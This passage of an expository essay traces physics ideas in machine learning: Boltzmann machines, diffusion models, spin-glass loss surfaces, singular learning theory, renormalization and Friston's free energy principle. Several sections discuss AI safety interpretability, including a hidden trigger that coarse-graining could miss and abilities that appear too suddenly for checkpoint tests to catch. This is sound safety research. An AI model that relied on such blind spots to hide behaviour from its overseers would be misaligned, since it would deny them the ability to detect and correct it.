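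According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Boltzmann machine was initially of limited practical use. Each learning step requires long simulations to estimate the averages. The restricted Boltzmann machine partly removes this difficulty because it has no connections within the visible layer or within the hidden layer. Once the visible neurons are fixed, the hidden ones are independent, so the computer can sample them all at once. In the 2000s Hinton found a fast approximate way to train restricted Boltzmann machines, and with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh he used them to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time. Other methods have since replaced this pretraining.

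Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. The prize honours some useful methods that machine learning took from models of magnets, but it does less to explain why today's networks succeed. Engineers train them with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer and needs no Boltzmann distribution. Mézard nevertheless sees deep conceptual links between modern networks and the statistical physics of the 1980s.

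### Diffusion models

Many programs that generate images use diffusion models, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in 2015 with inspiration from nonequilibrium thermodynamics. They add noise to an image in many small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − β) xₜ₋₁ + √β ε,

where x is the image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β is small. If β is 0.01, the original image has less than 1 per cent of its strength left after 1,000 steps. A neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps one after another.

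The idea of destroying the structure of the data slowly came from thermodynamics. If a diffusion process adds Gaussian noise in small enough steps, each reverse step is also very nearly Gaussian. The network then only has to learn the mean and perhaps the variance of each reverse step, which is much easier than learning the whole distribution of images at once.

The training objective can be derived from probability theory alone. Let q be the probability of a sequence of noisy images in the forward process and p its probability in the learned reverse process. For any image x₀, Jensen's inequality gives

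log p(x₀) ≥ average of [log p(x₀, …, x_T) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀)],

where T is the number of steps and the average is over the noise. Training makes the right side as large as possible. In a popular version that Jonathan Ho and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network simply predicts the noise in an image, and training minimises its squared error.

A textbook on diffusion models could therefore omit the thermodynamics without losing the method. But the analogy was still productive in 2015 because it led researchers to a new method, which they could then justify in other ways, as with superconductors and the Higgs mechanism.

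### Are loss surfaces like spin glasses?

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. Engineers usually do this with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates from a small random sample of the data how to reduce the loss, then changes the weights slightly in that direction. In large networks, this method rarely gets stuck in local minima where the loss is high. To explain this, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) proposed in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the loss surface resembles the energy of a spin glass.

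They studied networks whose neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all the paths through it. Each active path contributes an input multiplied by the H weights along the path, where H is one more than the number of hidden layers. After several simplifications, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

L = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}, with Σ wᵢ² = Λ,

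where Λ grows with the size of the network and the X are independent Gaussian random numbers. This is the energy of a spin glass whose spins can take any value, subject to a fixed total of squares, and interact in groups of H. Mathematicians had already shown that when such a system is large, almost all its local minima lie in a narrow band of low energies. Higher up there are almost only saddle points with many ways down. If the loss has the same structure, training a large network should almost always end at a good minimum.

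The independence assumption is very strong. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a million paths, and each input feeds 10,000 of them. The model replaces these repeated inputs with a million independent random numbers. It also assumes that paths are active at random, although the inputs and weights determine which paths are active. For one of the two loss functions, the correct labels drop out, so the model is the same whether the labels are sensible or random. The remaining assumptions are that many weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly through the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

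Choromanska and colleagues tested their spin-glass model of neural networks by training 1,000 networks of each of several sizes on small images of handwritten digits. As the networks grew from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, the final losses became more alike, as in their simulations of spin glasses. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so the corresponding spin glass has interactions only between pairs of spins (H = 2). Such a spin glass normally has only two minima, equally deep, so the experiment could not test the predicted band of many minima.

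Three of the researchers, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, asked in *Open Problem* (2015) whether anyone could drop some of the assumptions. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the calculation to other kinds of neurons in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020). But according to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), most later work used spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent, rather than trying to derive them from networks.

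Measurements of real training are evidence against a close match between neural networks and spin glasses. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) trained networks with between 60,000 and 300 million weights and compared them with a spin glass whose spins interact in threes. After sudden cooling, the spin glass gets stuck in high, wide valleys and would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom. The large networks reached a loss close to zero and then drifted along the bottom. Their training slowed with age, as the dynamics of a glass do, but apparently because more and more directions were flat, not because of barriers. Networks with too few weights for their data behaved much more like glasses. LeCun and Ben Arous, who had worked on the original proposal, were coauthors.

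The barriers in the spin-glass account also do not match those found in trained networks. In that account, the barrier between a local minimum and the global one grows with network size, but *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports almost flat paths between separately trained minima of image-recognition networks.

Structural glasses, such as window glass, may be a better comparison. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained about 10,000 small networks, and in many experiments they added noise that imitates heat. They found no sign of relaxation times that grow without limit, or of caging, in which neighbours trap a particle for a while. But at low temperatures the networks aged like glasses, and one measure of how the weights drift followed a power law that agrees with a theory of glasses. These results support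 only a few specific similarities, so each tool from glass physics needs its own test before anyone applies it to networks.

Training rarely moves along the flat paths between minima. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains this with entropy. They found that the valley around such a path curves more sharply with distance from the minima at its ends, and that random noise in training then pushes the weights back towards those ends. With thermal noise, the time spent at a point along a level valley is proportional to the valley's width there, and so to 1/√k, where k is the curvature across the valley. Where the curvature is four times as large, the system spends half as much time. The noise in stochastic gradient descent is not thermal, so this formula is only a guide, but Di Carlo and colleagues measured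 the rise in curvature directly in trained networks.

### What the successes share

Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and the perceptron problem each have an energy that follows exactly from the network's weights or the learning task, so researchers don't have to estimate it from surveys, as they would the coupling in a model of optimists and pessimists. They can check the premises by inspecting the couplings or generating random inputs. The theory also predicts numbers, such as 0.138 and 1.249, that a simulation or a proof could have contradicted.

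The spin-glass account of loss surfaces also began with an exact energy, since the loss is defined for every set of weights, and it made definite predictions. But its premises were weak, above all the assumption that the data could be replaced with independent random numbers. Counting the paths through a network is enough to show, without a new experiment, that the paths' inputs are not independent.

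## Free energy, phase transitions and renormalization in the study of trained networks

Choromanska and colleagues had to replace a network's data with random numbers to treat its loss as the energy of a spin glass. With Bayesian statistics, researchers can treat the loss as an energy without changing the data. Some AI safety researchers have built on this approach to study language models and describe their measurements in terms of free energy, susceptibility and phase transitions.

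### Bayes' theorem as a Boltzmann distribution

Suppose a model with weights w gives the i-th of n training examples the probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w). The loss L(w) is the average of −log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w), so the probability of all the data together is exp(−nL(w)). Let φ(w) be the prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights was before the data arrived. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, or updated, probability

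p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) / Z, where Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw.

Apart from the prior, the posterior is a Boltzmann distribution with energy nL(w) and temperature 1. Statisticians call Z the evidence, and it has the same form as the partition function, so −log Z is a free energy. If L is taken as the energy instead, the temperature is 1/n, so more data lowers it. For a coin that lands heads 7 times in 10, with a uniform prior on the bias w, Z = ∫ w⁷(1 − w)³ dw = 1/1320, and the free energy is about 7.2.

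In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a reason to use the Boltzmann distribution where there is no heat bath. Suppose someone knows only the average energy U of a system. Jaynes proposed choosing the probabilities p_s that maximise the entropy, −Σ p_s log p_s, because any other choice would assume information that the person does not have. The probabilities must add up to one and give the right average. With multipliers a and β for these two constraints, the maximum satisfies

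−log p_s − 1 − a − βE_s = 0,

so p_s is proportional to exp(−βE_s). The same rule works for a die. If all anyone knows is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of 3.5, the rule gives a six a probability of about 0.35 and a one about 0.05. A real die with that average might behave quite differently, since one that lands only on 4 and 5 would also have it. Jaynes's argument justifies the exponential as a cautious inference from a constraint, but somebody still has to find the right constraint.

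Any distribution without zero probabilities can be written in Boltzmann form, so the Bayesian identity does not need Jaynes's argument. The loss fixes the energy in advance, so nobody can adjust the energy to fit the answer. But rewriting Bayes' theorem in this way does not show which weights have a low loss or how Z changes as data accumulate.

### Flat minima and the free energy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, answers the question about Z when n is large. Take a single weight w with a flat prior. If the loss is w², then Z is proportional to ∫ exp(−nw²) dw = √(π/n), and the free energy is ½ log n plus a constant. If the loss is w⁴, the integral is about 1.81 n^(−1/4), and the free energy is ¼ log n plus a constant. In general,

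F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the minimum and λ is the learning coefficient. The coefficient also describes how quickly the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For w² this region has length 2ε^(1/2), and for w⁴ it has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

A smaller λ means a flatter minimum. With 1,000,000 examples, log n is about 13.8, so the flatter minimum gains ¼ × 13.8, or about 3.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If both minima have the same loss, the posterior gives the flatter one about 32 times as much probability.

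In a conventional statistical model, the data determine each of the d parameters, and λ is d/2. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that some changes to the weights do not affect the network's behaviour, and λ can be much smaller. Rao's *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* checks this difference in linear models whose evidence has an exact formula. In a regression of rank r, λ is r/2. With 100 parameters, rank 10 and a million examples, the conventional penalty would be too large by 45 log n, or about 620 nats. A calculation could have contradicted this claim about how the evidence depends on n.

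### Measuring λ in trained networks

Mathematicians know λ exactly only for fairly simple models, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still a study of bounds. For larger networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the neighbourhood of the trained weights w*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this estimate for transformers, the type of network behind most language models:

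λ̂ = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)].

The average is over weights drawn from a Boltzmann distribution with inverse temperature nβ, with a penalty for distance from w*. A computer draws them by following the gradient of the loss and adding random noise at every step. For a loss of w², the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), which gives λ̂ = ½. For w⁴, λ̂ = ¼. Physicists use the same calculation to find the average energy of a vibrating molecule.

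*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that the coefficient λ can differ between models with similar training losses. This matters for safety because two models could do equally well in training but use different internal algorithms, one of which might misbehave on unfamiliar inputs. *Patterning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that λ determines which of several equally good solutions the posterior favours. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, so the claim applies to trained networks only as far as gradient descent resembles drawing weights from the posterior.

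Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether such measurements agree with what parts of a network do. They used all 154 released checkpoints (training snapshots) of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings such as ([]()). They first removed or altered the outputs of individual components, and from the effects identified 26 of the model's 144 as a circuit for this task. Separately, they measured how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights.

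In the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimated coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature also correlated with changes in its effect on the predictions, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model. Most of the association therefore reflects a trend shared by the whole model, so curvature is a poor guide to where a particular ability is forming.

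They also found that the usual sampling method, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained model. A penalty strong enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected little except the penalty.

### Susceptibilities

Physicists can calculate a magnet's susceptibility, its response to a magnetic field, from its random fluctuations without applying a field. The Boltzmann form makes the same calculation possible for a network. If a small change h in the training data changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, differentiating the posterior average of any quantity A at h = 0 gives

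d⟨A⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(A, ΔL).

The covariance measures how A and ΔL vary together as the sampler moves around the trained weights. A researcher can therefore estimate the effects of many changes to the data without retraining the network for each one. Statisticians derived this result without using physics, and Paul Gustafson published a version in 1996 as "local case sensitivity".

*Structural Inference* (2025) applied susceptibilities to a language model with 3 million parameters and connected repeated patterns in text to the circuit that continues them. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured how the attention heads of Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, respond to 780,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in context. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openers, exponents in mathematics and brackets in multiple-choice questions. Half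 of them matched features that sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The matches are good evidence that the method finds real structure, but they do not validate the unmatched half.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the method to change a reward model, which scores possible responses so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots. Their model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, had learned to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected this bias, gave the comparisons new weights and retrained the model. On the benchmark, style favours the correct answer in easy questions and the wrong answer in hard ones.

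| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between easy and hard questions shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. The target for the reweighting came from the same benchmark, so improvement on it is weaker evidence than improvement on an unrelated test would be. A simpler method that reweighted comparisons by length alone did far worse.

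As a side effect, the new weights cut accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on easy safety questions where the model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation experiment. They then chose a more detailed target, which raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

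They call style bias a litmus test for alignment, because developers who cannot control something so simple have little reason to expect to control anything more consequential. That is reasonable, but passing the test is much weaker evidence of control than failing it is of a lack of control. The method needs a benchmark for the unwanted behaviour, and deception is harder to benchmark than a preference for long answers.

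### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objected to a different claim, about why large networks generalise. A network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and then recognise new ones, whereas a polynomial with as many coefficients could fit 50,000 points but would probably predict badly everywhere else. Supporters of the theory had suggested that the posterior favours minima with a low λ, and that these correspond to simple functions. Skalse argued that a low λ does not imply a simple function, because λ depends on how a model's weights encode functions.

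Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials up to x⁴, in which the coefficients of higher powers are products of more parameters. It does not seem to work as intended. Given enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model.

A model with one parameter is a better example. Let f(x) = (1 + u³)x², with a squared-error loss. If the true function is x², the loss near u = 0 is proportional to u⁶ and the coefficient λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero everywhere, the loss near u = −1 is quadratic and λ is ½. The zero function is simpler but has the higher coefficient, so Skalse's conclusion is right.

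Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work on applying the theory to AI, replied that λ measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and saw its value in studying phase transitions and emerging structure, where Skalse also thought it might help. Skalse's own explanation for why networks generalise well is that they encode simple functions in far more ways than complicated ones. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that research on this can also count as learning theory for singular models.

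### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorem and admires many of the experiments, but argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theorem does not explain them. The theorem keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of training examples, n, grows without limit. In a network with very many weights, the approximation may become accurate only when n is exponentially large.

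The theorem also requires the flatness to be exact. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The second term is larger close enough to zero, so λ is ½. But with β = 1, the estimator gives about 0.27 for 10,000 examples, 0.37 for a million and 0.50 for ten billion. At realistic sample sizes, the estimate is therefore not λ, but it is a useful measure of how flat the minimum is on that scale.

Vaintrob gives two cases closer to practice. In one, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A theory that treats the network's neurons as random draws from a common distribution predicts the free energy, and experiments confirm it. The leading term of the free energy comes from an integral over that distribution, whereas λ must be a rational number that describes a particular minimum.

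The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular limit applies here if each of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent components, is either clearly large or exactly zero. In real networks most of them fall off gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 10th value is 40 per cent of the first, the 100th is 16 per cent and the 1,000th is 6 per cent. No gap separates the large values from the small ones, and Vaintrob says that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The post leaves out much of the mathematics behind this claim.

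Measurements by Ji and colleagues support the objection. In the singular limit, the estimate should level off at λ as the temperature falls, but in Pythia-1B it kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of the inverse temperature at the lowest temperatures measured. They also found that fourth-order terms, the kind that make w⁴ differ from w², typically contributed 0.032 per cent of the estimate at an intermediate temperature, so almost everything the estimator measured near the trained weights was ordinary curvature.

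Wang and colleagues cite a proof, based on Watanabe's theory, that their susceptibility estimates converge to the right values in a suitable limit. But the reweighting experiment would have had the same result without the proof. Vaintrob recommends calling the measured quantities by their thermodynamic names, such as heat capacity for λ̂, and most of the findings would still hold under those names.

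### When a sudden change is a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a point where the free energy is not a smooth function of temperature or another control parameter. A finite Ising model has no such point, because its partition function is a finite sum of exponentials. Onsager's transition exists only in the limit of an infinite grid. The perceptron's threshold of 1.249 examples per weight is a phase transition in this sense, because the jump becomes perfectly sharp as the number of weights goes to infinity.

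Watanabe's formula can also produce a well-defined transition. Suppose solution A has λ = 20, and solution B has λ = 30 but a loss lower by 0.001 per example. A has the lower free energy until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. As n grows by about 5,000 around that point, the odds shift from ten to one in favor of A to ten to one in favor of B. The change is quick but smooth, and it would become a true jump only in a limit where the difference in λ grew indefinitely.

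During training, the number of steps changes while the amount of data usually stays fixed. Researchers have used local learning coefficients to mark stages in the training of small transformers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later begins to generalise, often suddenly. The free energy may explain why the later solution has higher posterior probability, but it does not predict the step at which gradient descent will find that solution.

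*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) varies the temperature directly in three kinds of small model. Quantities that describe the models' structure change smoothly, while susceptibilities peak where the structure changes. Such a peak alone doesn't establish a phase transition, because the heat capacity of a single atom with two energy levels also peaks, even though nothing about the atom is discontinuous. A better test is to repeat the measurement on increasingly large models and check whether the peak grows taller and narrower.

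Some jumps in measured performance come only from the choice of metric. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent. Whether an ability really appears abruptly matters to safety researchers, because tests on earlier checkpoints could give warning of a dangerous ability that forms gradually, but one that appears abruptly could be missing from one test and fully developed by the next.

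### Renormalization and field theory

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "crossover" when the features that matter change as an observer moves between scales, and notes that a crossover need not be a phase transition. The paper aims to adapt renormalization, which discards fine detail step by step, to the study of what happens inside networks. The goal is to guarantee that no disturbance in the discarded detail can change a chosen behaviour by more than a known amount.

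The best-developed mathematics concerns very wide networks. A network with one hidden layer of N neurons has the output

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ g(wᵢ · x),

where g is the response of a single neuron. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so f(x) is a sum of many independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it follows a bell curve as N grows. Field theorists call a system with this kind of statistics free, because its particles do not interact. With finite N, the excess kurtosis, one measure of departure from a bell curve, is 1/N of its value for a single term. Erbin, Lahoche and Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, build on a proposal to treat such corrections as interactions between particles. In the talk *NN/QFT correspondence* (2025), Ro Jefferson constructs a field theory explicitly for a class of networks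 and describes this as going "beyond the level of analogy".

Extending these results to trained networks is difficult. Greenspan and Vaintrob acknowledge in *Renormalization Redux* that in the standard infinite-width limit the weights barely change during training and the network cannot learn new features. Corrections to this limit have improved predictions on small images of handwritten digits, but simple Gaussian methods happen to work on those images, so Greenspan and Vaintrob doubt that the results will extend to models that need richer learning. They also clarify that "quantum field theory" here means its statistical counterpart, which has no quantum effects.

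In a magnet, scale means distance. Greenspan and Vaintrob count at least three candidates for scale in a neural network (its width, its depth and the resolution of its data), and existing methods differ in which they use. One commenter asked them whether field theory, given only chemical measurements of a tiger, could get beyond its overall thermodynamics to its cells and tissues. The reply compared networks to metals with impurities, where physicists describe the nearest impurities individually and average over the rest. Interpretability researchers might likewise describe a few circuits in detail and treat everything else as background. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the rest of a language model is uniform enough to average over.

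In *Is AI Physical?* (2025), Greenspan gives several reasons for caution. Theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, for instance by treating everything as Gaussian, and their assumptions may fail on messy web data. The techniques that do work may turn out to be theoretical computer science rather than physics. Greenspan also suspects that physicists' tricks and intuitions may work in physics only because an existing body of physics supports them.

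The 2026 proposal is similarly restrained. Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" and list ways it could fail, such as choosing the wrong notion of scale. The most serious failure for safety involves a feature that shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. Suppose a hidden trigger activates one direction in a network on one input in a million. That direction has almost no variance, so a method that ranks directions by variance would discard it early, along with the behaviour a safety researcher most needs to find. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with artificial data whose hierarchy is known in advance, so that they can detect when a method discards something important.

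## Physical principles proposed as laws of agency

In Bayesian learning, free energy is defined for a model that a statistician has chosen. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, applies a related quantity much more broadly. He proposed his free energy principle for the brain in 2006 and later extended it to everything that persists. It holds that any system with a boundary between itself and its surroundings behaves as if it were forming beliefs about those surroundings and minimising a free energy. In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a force that keeps as many futures open as possible. Both proposals resemble the principle of stationary action because they derive behaviour from a single quantity that a system supposedly maximises or minimises.

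### A bound on surprise

Suppose two causes, A and B, are equally likely, and an observation has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The overall probability of the observation is 0.5, so its surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, is 0.693. Bayes' theorem gives A a posterior probability of 0.8.

Realistic problems have too many causes for this calculation. Statisticians instead choose a guess q(c) for the probability of each cause c and calculate the variational free energy,

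F = Σ q(c) log [q(c)/p(o, c)] = −log p(o) + D,

where o is the observation and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true posterior. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprisal. At the true posterior, F is 0.693. A uniform guess gives 0.916, and the extra 0.223 is D. Lowering F therefore improves the guess, and nobody needs to know the posterior to calculate F. The training objective for diffusion models is the same kind of bound with the sign reversed.

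F also equals an average energy minus an entropy, which explains the name. But *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) states that F is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. Spector and Graham (2022) explain that the physical version describes a system by a few large-scale variables, such as temperature, while the small-scale ones behave as if they were random. The free energy principle does not specify either kind of variable.

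### From persistence to belief

Friston divides the world into external states, internal states and a Markov blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. For a bacterium, the sensory states might be its membrane and the active states the protein filaments beneath it.

| Step | Kind of claim |
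|---|---|
| The system follows a smooth rule plus random noise | Modelling assumption |
| The probabilities of its states settle into a steady state | Empirical |
| Its average motion combines a descent in surprisal with a circulation that leaves surprisal unchanged | Theorem, given a steady state |
| Inside and outside are independent once the blanket's state is known | Definition of a "thing"; empirical for any actual system |
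| The most likely internal state encodes probabilities for the external states | Stipulation |
| The most likely internal state moves so as to lower free energy | Supposed theorem, in dispute |
| The internal states amount to beliefs | Interpretation |

The definitions are so weak that an idealised house can satisfy them. Suppose heat passes between a room and the outdoors only through a wall, and all the temperatures fluctuate around a steady state. The temperature of the wall's outer face then determines both the most likely room temperature and the probabilities of different outdoor temperatures. On Friston's reading, the room has a belief about the weather. The principle applies only to things with more active and internal variables than sensory ones, but the house would meet this condition if we divided the room and the wall's inner face into enough small regions. Friston and colleagues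 also accept that one could swap the labels, so that the weather has beliefs about the room.

Friston and colleagues define the encoded probabilities q as the correct probabilities of the external states, given the sensory ones. D is then zero by definition, and F equals the surprisal of the thing's own states. The principle therefore comes close to the claim that, apart from circulation and noise, a thing moves towards the states it is usually in. They call the principle "(almost) tautological".

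They also acknowledge that the principle differs from ordinary statistics. In the example with causes A and B, the surprisal stays at 0.693, and a better guess lowers only D. Under the principle, D is always zero and only the surprisal changes. They answer that the most likely paths of such a system are also the paths of a Bayesian filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy data. This is a formal analogy, and for nonlinear systems it relies on an approximation that is accurate only over short times.

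### Does every boundary form a blanket?

Friston's 2013 version of the argument assumed that internal and external variables are independent given the sensory and active variables if neither directly influences the other. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) disproved this with a system of one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable. Each variable decays at rate 1, and every influence that Friston's scheme permits has strength −2/3. Given the sensory and active variables, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of 0.15, because both depend on past sensory and active values that the present values do not determine.

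Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and conceded that early versions had not made this explicit. The mathematics holds under that restriction, but the reply leaves open how many real systems meet both conditions.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines that question for weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can show the required behaviour. It finds that the blanket condition and the necessary limits on circulation both hold only in a narrow range of systems, in which the thing and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. The idealised house can meet this requirement, because heat flows both ways through the wall by the same rule. Living things generally do not meet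 it, because they depend on asymmetric exchanges of matter and energy with their environment.

The 2022 restatement avoids the problem by using the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. If the sources of noise are independent and the starting state is known, the internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's history. This theorem holds without a steady state, and the four-variable counterexample satisfies it. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct, but conjectures that a version based on paths will restore the principle's explanatory power. The theorem establishes a boundary between the two histories, but it does not show that either side has beliefs about the other.

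Philosophers have raised a related objection. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that writers often establish a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions that require a Friston blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that this is a risk but see a continuum between the two kinds of blanket.

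In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition in a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete and die, so they look like good candidates for "things". Pearson measured the statistical dependence between the concentration inside a spot and the concentration just outside it, using about 96,000 observations. The dependence was 0.075 nats without conditioning on a blanket. It rose to 0.130 after conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the spot's boundary, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and knowing it makes each side more informative about the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary instead reduced the dependence only to 0.061.

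A much thicker blanket worked. Once the state of a surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius was known, the inside of the spot gave almost no further information about what lay beyond the band. But disks of the same size placed where there was no spot needed a thinner band, so this independence comes mostly from diffusion and does not distinguish spots as things. Pearson tested particular blankets at single moments, so the result does not count against the version based on histories.

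### Beliefs that exist only on average

Biehl and colleagues also found that the probabilities encoded by internal states in the 2013 version could differ from the correct ones by any amount. Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered that the size of the error does not matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to a function does not change its slope. They admitted that nothing guarantees the error is the same everywhere.

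In newer versions, the beliefs belong to the average or most likely internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues consider this a different proposal that their proofs do not cover, but they also object that anyone who knows the blanket state can calculate that average, so it contains no information about the outside that the blanket lacks. It is therefore unclear why the beliefs should be attributed to the internal state rather than to the blanket.

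Averages cause another problem, because the average rate of change can differ from the rate at which an average changes. Take two variables with independent noise of equal strength:

dy/dt = −y + b + noise, db/dt = −b − y + noise.

Without noise, b and y would spiral in towards zero. With noise, they are uncorrelated in the steady state, so the most likely y stays at zero whatever b is. Its rate of change is therefore zero, but when b is 2, y rises at an average rate of 2. Aguilera and colleagues show that the 2019 and 2020 papers behind these newer versions implicitly treated the two rates as equal. In the weakly coupled systems they studied, the rates agree only without noise and when the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

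Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the inference emerges only on average, as when neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply by analogy that an evolving population may maximise its fitness on average, but knowing this helps little in predicting what a particular animal will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about these flows, but argue that the critics misread how surprisal relates to free energy. The objection about averages still matters for predicting an individual agent, which safety usually requires.

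### Can an unfalsifiable principle be useful?

Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action, which also can't be falsified and doesn't explain how to throw a ball. To apply the free energy principle, a researcher has to add a generative model, which specifies how hidden causes produce what the agent senses. Experiments can refute this model by testing its predictions.

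This is a reasonable defence of a method. Stationary action is useful to physicists even though almost any equation of motion follows from some Lagrangian, because a few simple Lagrangians cover a vast number of cases. The free energy principle would be useful in the same way if it led researchers to generative models that predict behaviour better than the models they would have built without it. A single model's successes support the principle more weakly, because the principle would also have been compatible with that model's failure. Frieden's extreme physical information had the same weakness, because the user supplied the term that contained the physics.

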